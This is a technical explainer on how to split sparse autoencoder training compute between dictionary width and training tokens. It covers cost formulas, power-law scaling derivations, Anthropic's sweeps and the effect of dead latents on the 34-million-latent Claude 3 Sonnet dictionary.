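# How to divide training compute between sparse autoencoder width and training tokens

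## Why width and training tokens compete for the same compute

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can interpret. For every token of text (a word or a piece of one), each layer of the language model produces an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A single entry of this vector rarely means anything by itself. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents far more features (concepts or properties of the text) than the vector has entries, so each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the directions overlap slightly. An SAE rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large set. If training goes well, one direction corresponds to mentions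 of the Golden Gate Bridge and another to Python functions that add numbers.

Each direction belongs to one hidden unit of the SAE, called a latent. Training an SAE requires choosing its width $n$, the total number of latents, and the number of training tokens $T$. The compute required is roughly proportional to $nT$, so with a fixed amount of compute, a wider SAE gets fewer training tokens.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

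Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper from OpenAI, write the baseline SAE as follows, for an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ has $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Multiplying it by the activation vector gives one score per latent, and the ReLU function turns negative scores into zero. The decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ has $d$ rows and $n$ columns. Column $i$ is the direction that belongs to latent $i$, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up these columns in proportion to the latent activations $z$. The two vectors $b$ are offsets. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

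$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The squared difference measures the reconstruction error, and its mean over tokens is the MSE. The term with $\lambda$ is the L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the latent activations and so pushes most of them to zero. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between low L0 and accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that, on one layer of a four-layer transformer with 131,072 latents in every run, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut L0 from 82 to 9 and raised the normalised MSE from 0.095 to 0.255.

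The L1 penalty has a side effect: it shrinks every activation towards zero, including those that ought to be large. Gao and colleagues drop it and use a rule from Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, which keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}))$$

The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and L0 equals $k$ by construction. Experimenters can hold $k$ fixed, which makes SAEs of different widths much easier to compare. With an L1 penalty, L0 can drift whenever the width or the amount of training changes.

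Raw MSE depends on the scale of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the MSE from always predicting the mean activation. Explained variance (EV) is one minus that ratio, so an EV of 0.7 means the reconstruction captures 70% of the variance of the activations.

### What extra width finds

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that width matters. The researchers trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A single San Francisco latent in the narrowest SAE splits into two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. Some concepts appear only with more width. For example, the two wider SAEs have a group of earthquake latents, and the researchers found nothing like it in the same neighbourhood of the 1-million SAE. Even in the widest SAE, they found latents for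 only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all.

Whether a concept gets its own latent depends largely on how often it occurs in text. Frequently mentioned chemical elements almost always had their own latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not. Templeton and colleagues extrapolate that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with roughly a billion working latents, and they think they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature in the model.

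A wider SAE is not necessarily more useful, though. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could have latents so dense that one lies close to any possible activation vector. It would reconstruct activations perfectly without explaining them. Reconstruction error therefore becomes a worse proxy for how useful the latents are as SAEs approach this extreme.

### Where the cost comes from

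Take one training token. Multiplying its activation vector by the $n$-by-$d$ encoder matrix takes $nd$ multiplications and about as many additions, so $2nd$ operations. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, list six computations in a training step: the forward passes through encoder and decoder, and the gradients for the encoder, the decoder, the latents and the offset $b_{pre}$. Done naively, each costs about the same $2nd$ per token. That gives $12nd$, which matches their rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token for a network with $2nd$ weights. Over the whole run,

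$$C = c \cdot n \cdot T, \qquad c \approx 12d$$

The model being studied fixes $d$, so whoever trains the SAE chooses only $n$ and $T$. Templeton and colleagues state the same proportionality in terms of training steps, which is equivalent when the batch size is constant and each activation is used once. $C$ excludes the compute needed to run the language model and produce the activations. It also excludes the disk space needed to store them, which Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) describe as a frequent bottleneck in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*.

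Most of the $12nd$ is unnecessary in a TopK SAE, because only $k$ of the $n$ latents are non-zero on any token. Typically $k$ is in the tens or low hundreds, while $n$ is in the thousands or millions. Gao and colleagues wrote sparse kernels, low-level GPU routines that skip the multiplications by zero. The decoder's forward pass then uses only the $k$ columns of the active latents. The decoder and encoder gradients use only those latents' columns and rows, and the latent gradient needs only $k$ values. For $b_{pre}$, they sum the gradients over the batch before multiplying by the encoder weights, so the multiplication happens once per batch instead of once per token.

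The encoder's forward pass does not shrink in this way, because finding the $k$ largest scores requires computing all $n$ of them. One of the six computations therefore stays dense, which limits the saving to a factor of six, the theoretical limit Gao and colleagues give. The constant $c$ falls from $12d$ towards $2d$, but the compute still grows in proportion to $n$ and to $T$. An inactive latent takes as much compute in this pass as an active one, because the encoder has to compute its score on every token to find that it is not among the top $k$.

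The same thing happens in the cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose latents read from one layer and write to several later ones. In the operation count from *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), sparse decoding replaces the width with the number of active latents in the decoder term, but the encoder term still grows with the width.

Some designs reduce the encoder's compute directly. The Switch SAE of Mudide and colleagues divides the latents among $N$ smaller "expert" SAEs and trains a router to send each token to one of them, which cuts the operations per token by roughly $N$. On GPT-2 small, with $k = 32$, it often matched the MSE of an ordinary TopK SAE while using about a tenth of the compute. At equal width it did worse, probably because several experts had to use latents for the same feature. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*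 (2025) uses factorisation to reduce the encoder's compute. These designs lower $c$, but for a given design and number of experts, doubling the width still doubles the compute.

The SAEs in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) have 65,536 latents, with $d = 4{,}096$ and one billion training tokens. By the formula above, training one takes about $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations without sparse kernels, and a little over $5 \times 10^{17}$ with the maximum savings from those kernels.

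### One budget, two dictionaries

Suppose the budget allows $n \cdot T = 10^{15}$. It pays for 1 million latents on 1 billion tokens, or for 4 million latents on 250 million tokens. Researchers often call an SAE's set of latents a dictionary, so the choice is between two dictionaries at the same price. With $k = 32$, and counting a rare feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens, they compare like this:

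| | Narrow, long run | Wide, short run |
|---|---|---|
| Width $n$ | 1 million | 4 million |
| Training tokens $T$ | 1 billion | 250 million |
| Product $n \cdot T$ | $10^{15}$ | $10^{15}$ |
| Average activations per latent ($kT/n$) | 32,000 | 2,000 |
| Occurrences of the rare feature | 100 | 25 |

A narrow dictionary gives each latent plenty of training examples, but many features may get no latent. Rare features are the first to go without one, because a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens lowers the average error very little. The reconstruction then approximates these features with broader latents or leaves them out.

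The wide dictionary has room for more features but far fewer examples to fit them with. Four times as many latents share a quarter of the activations, so the average number of activations per latent falls sixteenfold. Some latents will point in roughly the right direction without having converged, and others will never come into use. A dictionary of any width cannot learn a latent for a feature that does not occur in the training activations, and shorter training leaves more rare features missing or almost missing from those activations.

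A latent is dead if it has not activated over some window of tokens, which Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both set at 10 million. This cutoff is a convention, and it can label a latent for a rare feature as dead even when the latent works. If occurrences are independent, a latent that perfectly tracks the rare feature in the table would still be silent through about 37% of such windows. Gao and colleagues report that the proportion of dead latents tends to rise with width unless the training recipe counteracts it, so the live width (the number of latents still working at the end of training) can be much smaller than the nominal width.

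An SAE has converged when further tokens improve its loss by less than a tolerance that researchers choose. A tight tolerance can require many more tokens than a loose one.

Anthropic's update gives one example of an equal-compute swap, in which halving the number of latents and doubling the training time changed MSE and the L1 term by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. Anthropic describes its updates as preliminary results, comparable to remarks at a lab meeting, and doesn't give the widths or token counts here, so the 30% is anecdotal. The example still shows that the choice of measure can decide which dictionary looks better, since the two settings were about equal on training loss but the narrower dictionary, trained for longer, was clearly sparser.

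### Power laws and the precedent from language models

Researchers usually use a power law, $y = a x^b$, to describe how an SAE improves with width, tokens or compute. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope $b$. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a typical example, in which normalised MSE follows $0.61\,n^{-0.12}$ for SAEs of width $n$ on embeddings of astronomy abstracts, with $k = 16$. Doubling the width lowers the error by about 8%. Halving the error would take more than 300 times the width, if the power law held that far.

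Language-model researchers earlier faced a similar choice between a larger model and more training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, and advised training very large models on modest amounts of data and stopping well before convergence. GPT-3 and Gopher were consistent with that advice, with only one or two training tokens per parameter according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow equally, each with the square root of compute ($C^{0.5}$). Its 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, used the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the data, and outperformed it on a wide range of tests. The combination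 of model size and training tokens that gives the lowest loss for a given compute budget is now called "compute-optimal".

The derivation is short. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, gives the loss formula as

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of model parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $E$ the irreducible loss that no amount of either removes. Compute is proportional to $N \cdot D$, the same form as the cost of an SAE. Substituting $D = C/(cN)$ and setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives

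$$N_{opt} \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D_{opt} \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The larger share of a growing budget goes to whichever quantity has the smaller exponent, because its term falls more slowly and needs bigger increases in that quantity to keep pace with the other term. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this result and notes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal for language models, which produces the even split.

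Training compute has the same form for SAEs as for language models, so the same method applies, and Anthropic's team explicitly adopted it. But the exponents may not be equal for SAEs, so they have to be measured in new experiments. The aim also differs, since people train a language model for its predictions and an SAE for its latents, and the $n$ and $T$ that minimise the loss may not give the best latents.

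Compute $C$ is proportional to $n \cdot T$, so if the best width $n$ grows as $C^{a}$, the best number of tokens $T$ has to grow as $C^{1-a}$. With $a = 0.5$, a hundred times the compute allows ten times the width and ten times the tokens. With $a = 0.75$, it allows about 32 times the width but only 3.2 times the tokens. Templeton and colleagues suggest one reason to expect $a = 0.5$. If an SAE has to see each feature some fixed number of times to learn it, the tokens it needs grow in proportion to the number of features. Whether trained SAEs behave this way has to be measured.

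## Anthropic's sweeps and the power laws for width and training steps

In the spring of 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team measured how the best SAE width and number of training steps grow with compute, first on a four-layer transformer and then on Claude 3 Sonnet. Each time, they trained many SAEs of different widths for different numbers of steps and calculated how much compute each run used. They then recorded the lowest loss at each level of compute, along with the width and step count that reached it.

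### The April 2024 sweep

For the first sweep, Anthropic took activations from the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to) after the third of the four layers. It varied the number of latents and the number of training steps and held everything else fixed, including the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the batch size (the number of activation vectors per step).

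The loss was MSE plus five times L1. Written out for one token, with $z_i$ the activation of latent $i$ and $W_{dec,i}$ its decoder column, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + 5\sum_i z_i\,\|W_{dec,i}\|_2$$

The penalty includes the length of each decoder column because training could otherwise shrink every $z_i$ and lengthen the columns to match, which would make the penalty almost vanish without changing the reconstruction. The coefficient 5 has a fixed meaning only because the team first rescales the activations to a standard average length. Losses with different coefficients are not comparable, so the whole sweep had to use one coefficient. The researchers also tried other weightings of MSE and L1, and of MSE and L0, and found qualitatively similar results.

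A sweep like this gives a clean trend only if wider SAEs reliably reach a lower loss. Under Anthropic's 2023 recipe, very wide SAEs often ended with a higher loss, many dead latents or many near-copies of the same latent. The April recipe fixed this for SAEs with up to a few million latents, and the team attributed most of the improvement to the penalty above, which lets decoder columns take any length.

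The runs Anthropic reported with this recipe used 131,072 latents and 200,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or about 819 million tokens in total and 6,250 per latent. On the four-layer transformer's residual stream, with the coefficient at 5, about 33 latents were active on each token, so the average latent would have activated roughly 200,000 times over a run of that length. Anthropic says its recipe left fewer than 1% of latents dead. It called 200,000 steps a reasonable default but used its scaling laws to set the actual number.

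### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues repeated the exercise for Claude 3 Sonnet, with the same coefficient of 5 and a single pass over the data. At the best allocation for each budget, the loss fell roughly as a power law in compute. The best number of latents and the best number of steps also grew roughly as power laws, with the number of latents growing "somewhat more quickly". The researchers noted that this last trend might change at budgets higher than those they tested.

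Anthropic's paper gives no exponents in the text. It leaves units off some plots because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary. In *Reading*, a blog post about the paper, Silva complains that the missing units make it hard to take anything useful from the scaling-law plots.

The wording still limits the exponents. If the best width grows as $C^a$, "more quickly" means that $a$ is above 0.5, and $a$ is below 1 because the best number of steps also grew. "Somewhat" suggests a value nearer 0.5, though that is a guess from one word. If $a$ were 0.55, a hundred times the compute would give 12.6 times the width and 7.9 times the tokens, so each latent would get 37% fewer tokens. If $a$ were 0.6, it would give 15.8 times the width and 6.3 times the tokens, with 60% fewer tokens per latent.

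The measured trend differs slightly from the even split expected if every feature needed a fixed number of examples. As compute budgets grow, the dictionaries with the lowest loss are trained on less data per latent. Templeton and colleagues used this analysis to choose the number of steps for their 34-million-latent run, and 65% of its latents were dead by the end of training.

### Why power laws arise

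Anthropic's researchers present their power laws as observations and don't derive them. All of them follow if SAE loss has the additive form already given for language models, with width in place of model size:

$$L(n, T) = E + A\,n^{-\alpha} + B\,T^{-\beta}$$

For an SAE, the second term would come mostly from features that have no latent of their own, and the third from latents that training has not yet fitted. With Anthropic's loss, $E$ can't be zero, because even a perfect dictionary has to activate some latents to reconstruct anything, and the L1 penalty adds to the loss when it does.

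Fixing the budget at $n \cdot T = K$, where $K = C/c$, and minimising over the width as before gives the condition

$$\alpha A\,n^{-\alpha} = \beta B\,T^{-\beta}$$

This condition has a simple reading. Widening the dictionary by 1% lowers the width term by about $\alpha$ per cent of itself and raises the token term by about $\beta$ per cent of itself, and at the best width the gain and the loss cancel. The two error terms therefore stand in the ratio $\beta$ to $\alpha$ at the optimum, whatever the budget. Solving for the width and the tokens gives

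$$n^* = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}} K^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad T^* = \left(\frac{\beta B}{\alpha A}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}} K^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

Since $K$ is proportional to $C$, the exponents are the same as for language models, and width grows faster than tokens exactly when $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. Putting $n^*$ and $T^*$ back into the loss gives the remaining law:

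$$L^*(C) = E + \text{const} \cdot C^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, worked through the same problem for language models, using benchmark pass rates instead of training loss. They minimised a formula of this shape with the product of parameters and tokens held fixed. Their exponents for the best model size and number of tokens match the ones above, and they write the exponent for compute as $(1/\alpha + 1/\beta)^{-1}$, which equals $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. They call the compute law the "envelope" of the two-variable law, meaning the curve through the best point at every budget.

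If SAEs follow the formula, Anthropic's finding means that $\beta > \alpha$. Doubling the tokens then cuts the training error by a larger fraction than doubling the width cuts the width error. For example, with the made-up exponents $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the best width grows as $C^{0.6}$, the best number of tokens grows as $C^{0.4}$, and the part of the loss above $E$ falls as $C^{-0.12}$.

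The additive form may well be wrong to treat the training error as independent of width, since a wider dictionary has more latents to fit from the same data. If the last term is really $B\,n^{\delta}\,T^{-\beta}$, with $\delta$ positive, the same steps give a width exponent of $\beta/(\alpha+\beta+\delta)$, and width grows faster than tokens only if $\beta > \alpha + \delta$. Anthropic's result is then a little surprising, because a positive $\delta$ pushes the optimum towards more tokens. The inference that $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$ still holds, since $\alpha + \delta > \alpha$.

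A second complication is the loss floor $E$. The derivation gives a power law for the loss above $E$, while the raw loss flattens towards $E$ on logarithmic axes. Anthropic's "approximately" is compatible with a floor that is small or one that is still far below the losses in the range tested, and a sweep over a limited range can't easily distinguish the two.

### What a wrong split costs

Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated what happens when someone spends the budget on the wrong split. Let $r$ be the width divided by the best width for the budget, so that $r = 2$ means twice the best width and half the best number of tokens. In the notation used here, the loss above $E$ is larger than its minimum by the factor

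$$\Phi(r) = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\,r^{-\alpha} + \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\,r^{\beta} \approx 1 + \frac{\alpha\beta}{2}(\ln r)^2$$

The approximation holds near $r = 1$. It has no term proportional to $\ln r$, which is why small mistakes cost so little. Exponents for SAEs tend to be small, and that makes the bottom of the curve flatter still. With the made-up exponents 0.2 and 0.3, the numbers are these:

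| Width relative to the best | Tokens relative to the best | Increase in loss above $E$ | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10 | 15% | 69% |
| 1/4 | 4 | 5.6% | 36% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.4% | 11% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1.5% | 12% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 10 | 1/10 | 18% | 74% |

The last column shows how much less compute a well-split run would need to reach the same loss. These values are much larger than those in the loss column because loss falls so slowly with compute that lowering it by even 1.5% takes a good deal more compute. Whether the optimum counts as flat depends on whether a researcher cares more about loss or compute.

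Anthropic's April update gives an example of this flatness. Training half as many latents for twice as long changed MSE and L1 by less than 1% each, so the combined loss also changed by less than 1%. When the team tuned its recipe, it looked for changes that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, so by that standard the two dictionaries performed equally well.

One would expect a tie if the best width lay between the two. With the illustrative exponents and a small $E$, a difference under 1% puts the wider run at roughly 1.1 to 1.8 times the best width and the narrower run at half that. A larger $E$ would widen the range, because 1% of the total loss would be a bigger share of the part that width and training can change. Very small exponents would also produce a tie almost anywhere, so the case is evidence that the loss curve is flat but only weak evidence about where its minimum is.

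L0 fell by 30% while L1 barely moved, so each active latent must have contributed about 40% more on average. The loss penalizes total activation, regardless of whether it comes from many weak latents or fewer strong ones. A researcher can therefore choose a width along the valley floor on other grounds. The narrower dictionary was sparser and leaves half as many latents to interpret, but it needed twice as many activations from the language model, and $n \cdot T$ doesn't include the compute used to generate them.

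This flatness makes the exponents hard to estimate. If runs at twice and half the best width have losses only 1.5% above the optimum, a little noise in the measured losses can shift the apparent best width by a factor of two. If that happened at the top end of a sweep covering a hundredfold range of compute, the fitted exponent $a$ would move by $\log 2 / \log 100$, about 0.15, which is more than the gap between an even split and $C^{0.6}$. Sweeps with many runs average out some of this noise, but without published exponents or error bars, "somewhat more quickly" is a fairly weak basis for preferring width.

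Keeping tokens per latent constant also raises the loss only slightly over a moderate range of compute. Suppose a run at the optimum, with the same illustrative exponents, gets a hundred times the compute. The best split leaves 57.5% of the original loss above $E$, while multiplying both width and tokens by ten leaves 57.9%, equivalent to wasting about 5% of the compute. A team making this mistake would take a long time to notice it. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the penalty eventually grows, because the loss above $E$ on a fixed-ratio path falls only as $C^{-\min(\alpha,\beta)/2}$, which here is $C^{-0.10}$ instead of $C^{-0.12}$.

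### The separate learning-rate sweep

Templeton and colleagues swept width and step count at one learning rate, then tried a range of learning rates for the best width and step count at each of several budgets. The best learning rate fell as the budget grew, again roughly as a power law. They extrapolated this trend to the budgets of the larger runs, tried a narrow range of learning rates based on it, and kept the one with the lowest loss. Gao and colleagues also swept learning rates at small scale and extrapolated to their large runs.

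Trying every combination of ten widths, ten step counts and five learning rates would take 500 runs. Tuning the learning rate after the first sweep takes only 100 runs for that sweep and five more for each budget checked afterwards. However, the second sweep showed that the first had used the wrong learning rate at most budgets. If long runs in particular need a lower rate, the fixed rate would have hurt them and made extra width look better than it is. The published trend doesn't show whether they do, because width and steps both grew along the line of best runs, and either could explain the falling rate. Anthropic acknowledged in April that tuning the learning rate jointly with width and steps might change the scaling trends, and expected the details to vary with the model and layer too.

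Extrapolation is also risky. Schaeffer and colleagues found that their language-model fits gave reliable predictions only once the largest model in the fit was within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. Fits on smaller models gave unstable exponents. No comparable result exists for Anthropic's sweeps, and the gap between the largest sweep run and the 34-million-latent run is not public.

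### Training loss as a measure of quality

All of this optimises the training loss, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledged the weakness of that choice. They had no gold standard for dictionary quality, but they found that, with a coefficient of 5, dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, a lower L0 and fewer dead latents. Templeton and colleagues nonetheless had "little confidence that it is optimal" and thought a different coefficient or objective might work better. The April update warned that a low loss might stop indicating a useful dictionary at sufficient scale, and recommended that people keep looking at the latents. Gao and colleagues object that comparing losses across widths isn't a fair test, because a wider SAE reaches a low MSE more easily.

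Anthropic also soon moved away from the loss it had swept. It confirmed a significant benefit from replacing L1-penalised SAEs with TopK SAEs or with Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. By January 2025 it had settled on another recipe. Each latent outputs its score only if the score exceeds a threshold learned for that latent in training, and the sparsity penalty levels off for strong activations, making it more like a count of active latents than like L1. An additional small penalty gives inactive latents a gradient, which the team found extremely helpful against dead latents. The batch size was 32,768, eight times that of the April runs, and the default learning rate was four times higher.

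The January recipe still takes its learning rate and number of steps from scaling laws whose exponents are again unpublished. There is no particular reason to expect $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be the same as before. For example, a penalty that activates otherwise silent latents ought to make added width more useful, which would change the best split. Anyone using the newer recipe would do better to run a small sweep than to rely on the trend from May 2024.

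### A compute fit on text embeddings

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* is a partial replication from outside the large labs. It trains TopK SAEs with 3,072 to 12,288 latents on embeddings, which are single vectors that each summarise a whole text, in this case the abstracts of 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 computer science papers. Each SAE was trained for about 13,200 steps of 1,024 abstracts, which is about 50 passes over the astronomy data or nearly 90 over the computer science data, whereas Anthropic used each activation once. No latents were dead at the end of training.

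They counted the operations spent at each step and fitted normalised MSE as a power law in compute. The exponent was $-0.11$ for $k = 16$, $-0.13$ for $k = 32$, $-0.16$ for $k = 64$ and $-0.13$ for $k = 128$, so ten times the compute cut the error by 22% to 31%. The fits were close, with R-squared above 0.93, but the widths spanned only a factor of four, which is a short range for a power law. The individual runs are also a little noisy. At $k = 128$ on the astronomy data, going from 4,608 latents to 6,144 raised the error from 0.1033 to 0.1048.

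The exponents for width alone, at a fixed $k$, ran from $-0.12$ to $-0.18$, almost the same as those for compute. Under the additive formula, the compute exponent $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ should always be smaller in magnitude than the width exponent $\alpha$, but at $k = 64$ on the astronomy abstracts it was larger, at 0.16 compared with 0.15. This is probably because every SAE trained for about the same number of steps, so their final compute differed almost entirely because of width. The fits support a power law in compute on a very different kind of data, but they don't provide an estimate of how the best number of steps grows, because that would take runs of different lengths at each width.

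## The 34-million-latent Claude dictionary and the effect of dead latents

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet and report using the scaling analysis to set the number of training steps only for the largest. All three activated fewer than 300 latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The dictionaries differed greatly in how many of their latents were dead at the end of training, which the researchers measured on a sample of 10 million tokens.

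| Width $n$ | Dead share | Live width | Compute per live latent, relative to a dictionary with none dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | 1.02 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1.5 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 2.9 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published shares, which are rounded. From the narrowest dictionary to the widest, the width rises 32-fold but the live width only 11-fold, which is a slope of $\ln 11.4 / \ln 32$, or about 0.70, on logarithmic axes. The slope is also 0.70 between the first two dictionaries and between the last two, so the live width $m$ grows roughly as $n^{0.7}$ over this range. Three rounded points are weak evidence for a power law, and this one can't continue much below 1 million latents, where it would predict more live latents than the dictionary contains.

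Suppose the part of the loss that extra width can remove is $A\,m^{-\alpha}$, where $m$ is the number of live latents. With $m$ growing as $n^{0.7}$, where $n$ is the nominal width, this part of the loss falls as $n^{-0.7\alpha}$, so an exponent fitted against nominal width will be about 0.7 of the true one. A fitted exponent of 0.12 would correspond to a true one of 0.17. Doubling the nominal width would then cut this part of the loss by 8%, while doubling the number of live latents would cut it by 11%. These figures are calculated from the assumed formula, and nobody has published such a fit.

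Templeton and colleagues have some evidence that live width is the right variable. They measured how common a concept must be in the training text before a dictionary is likely to have a latent for it. The curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided once they rescaled each curve by its dictionary's number of live latents. But this result is about which concepts the dictionaries cover, and loss could behave differently.

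Dead latents also increase the compute needed to capture rare concepts under their estimate. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs about a billion *live* latents. If live width kept growing as $n^{0.7}$, a dictionary with a billion live latents would need about 19 billion in total, 95% of them dead. Extrapolating that far from three points is unreliable, but it shows why the dead share matters so much to the compute that width requires.

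### Why latents die

In an SAE with a ReLU, a latent learns only from tokens on which its score is positive. If its decoder direction does little to reduce the error, the L1 penalty outweighs its contribution on those tokens, so training lowers its encoder weights and offset. It then activates on fewer tokens, and eventually on none. Neither term of the loss then gives it a gradient, so its weights stop changing. In its February 2024 update, Anthropic described the problem as the penalty killing latents before they find a useful direction, and called this a constant struggle.

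Latents can also die without an L1 penalty. In a TopK SAE, only $k$ latents are active on each token, and a latent that is never among them receives no gradient from the reconstruction error. This is worse in wider SAEs because the latents that become active first learn the common patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists this competition among the causes of dead latents, along with initial weights that point at regions of activation space with few activations and a sparsity penalty that is too strong early in training.

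### How dead latents distort a scaling fit

The most obvious problem with dead latents is that they use compute, because the encoder scores them along with the live ones. By the end of the 34-million-latent run, 65% of the encoder's work went to latents that contributed nothing. Some of that work may have been unavoidable, since extra latents give training more chances to find good directions. But if an SAE with 11.7 million latents, all alive, could have reached the same loss on the same tokens, it would have needed 35% of the compute.

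A constant dead share would do little harm to a scaling law. If 30% of latents died at every width, the fitted constant $A$ would change and the exponents would stay the same. The trouble comes from a dead share that rises with width. With $m \propto n^{s}$, the width term falls as $n^{-s\alpha}$, and the optimum from the additive formula becomes

$$n^* \propto C^{\frac{\beta}{s\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad T^* \propto C^{\frac{s\alpha}{s\alpha+\beta}}$$

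Since $s$ is below 1, doubling the nominal width less than doubles the number of live latents. To keep the two error terms in balance, the best nominal width therefore has to grow faster with compute than it would if every latent were live.

Dead latents could also explain why Anthropic found that the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. If $\alpha = \beta$, so that live latents and tokens matter equally, and $s = 0.7$, the best nominal width grows as $C^{0.59}$ and the best number of tokens as $C^{0.41}$. The live width also grows as $C^{0.41}$, so each live latent gets the same number of tokens at every budget. Anthropic's result could therefore reflect an even split between tokens and live latents. Whether it does depends on how many latents died in the sweep's runs, which Anthropic hasn't published.

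The share of dead latents also varies with the length of the run. When Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with at least one of their two remedies, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell, so a run that stops early ends with more of them. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports a similar pattern for TopK SAEs on a weather-forecasting network. SAEs with small $k$, especially wide ones, took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some never did. Among the sparser SAEs, extra width had no measurable effect on the validation loss, which the paper suggests may be due to unrevived latents. A sweep over runs like these would find a width exponent near zero, even though the same widths might have been useful with more tokens.

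Learning rate also affects the number of dead latents. Gao and colleagues observed anecdotally that lower learning rates gave fewer dead latents, and that decaying the rate on an SAE trained to the best loss for its compute also reduced the number. Anthropic's fixed rate was probably too high for the high-compute runs in its sweep, so those runs may have had more dead latents than they would have at a well-chosen rate.

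### Extrapolating from a sweep with few dead latents

In April 2024, Anthropic reported that under 1% of latents were dead, but warned that reconstruction error at initialisation rose with width, which might cause problems for sufficiently wide SAEs. A 4-million-latent dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet then ended with 35% of its latents dead.

Suppose a team fits its scaling laws to a sweep with no dead latents, with the same made-up exponents as before ($\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.3$). It then trains at the recommended width for a much larger budget, and only 35% of the latents survive. The width term is 23% larger than the fit predicts, since $0.35^{-0.2} = 1.23$. This term makes up 60% of the predicted loss above $E$ at the optimum, so the actual loss above $E$ is 14% higher than predicted. If the original law had held, the team could have reached the same loss with about a third of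 the compute.

However, the recommended split is only slightly worse than the best one. If live width grows as $n^{0.7}$ around that point, the true optimum is at about 72% of the recommended width, and moving there would lower the loss above $E$ by only 0.2%. The loss changes little with width near the optimum, so in this example keeping latents alive would help far more than correcting the split.

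### The 10-million-token window

As dictionaries get wider, the 10-million-token window becomes more likely to count a working latent as dead. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary is more than 50% likely to include a concept once the concept's frequency passes a threshold slightly below one over the number of live latents. For the 1-million dictionary, that threshold is about once per million tokens, so a latent for a concept at the threshold should activate about ten times in the window. For the 34-million dictionary, the threshold is about once per 12 million tokens, which is less than once per window.

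If the latent activates only on those tokens and they occur independently, its chance of staying silent through the window is almost zero in the narrowest dictionary, about 3% in the 4-million dictionary and about 43% in the widest. The 65% of latents reported as dead may therefore include working latents for rare concepts, in which case the true live width is above 11.7 million and the true slope is above 0.70. A sample of a billion tokens would help distinguish these latents from dead ones, because a latent that activates once in 12 million tokens would activate about 85 times.

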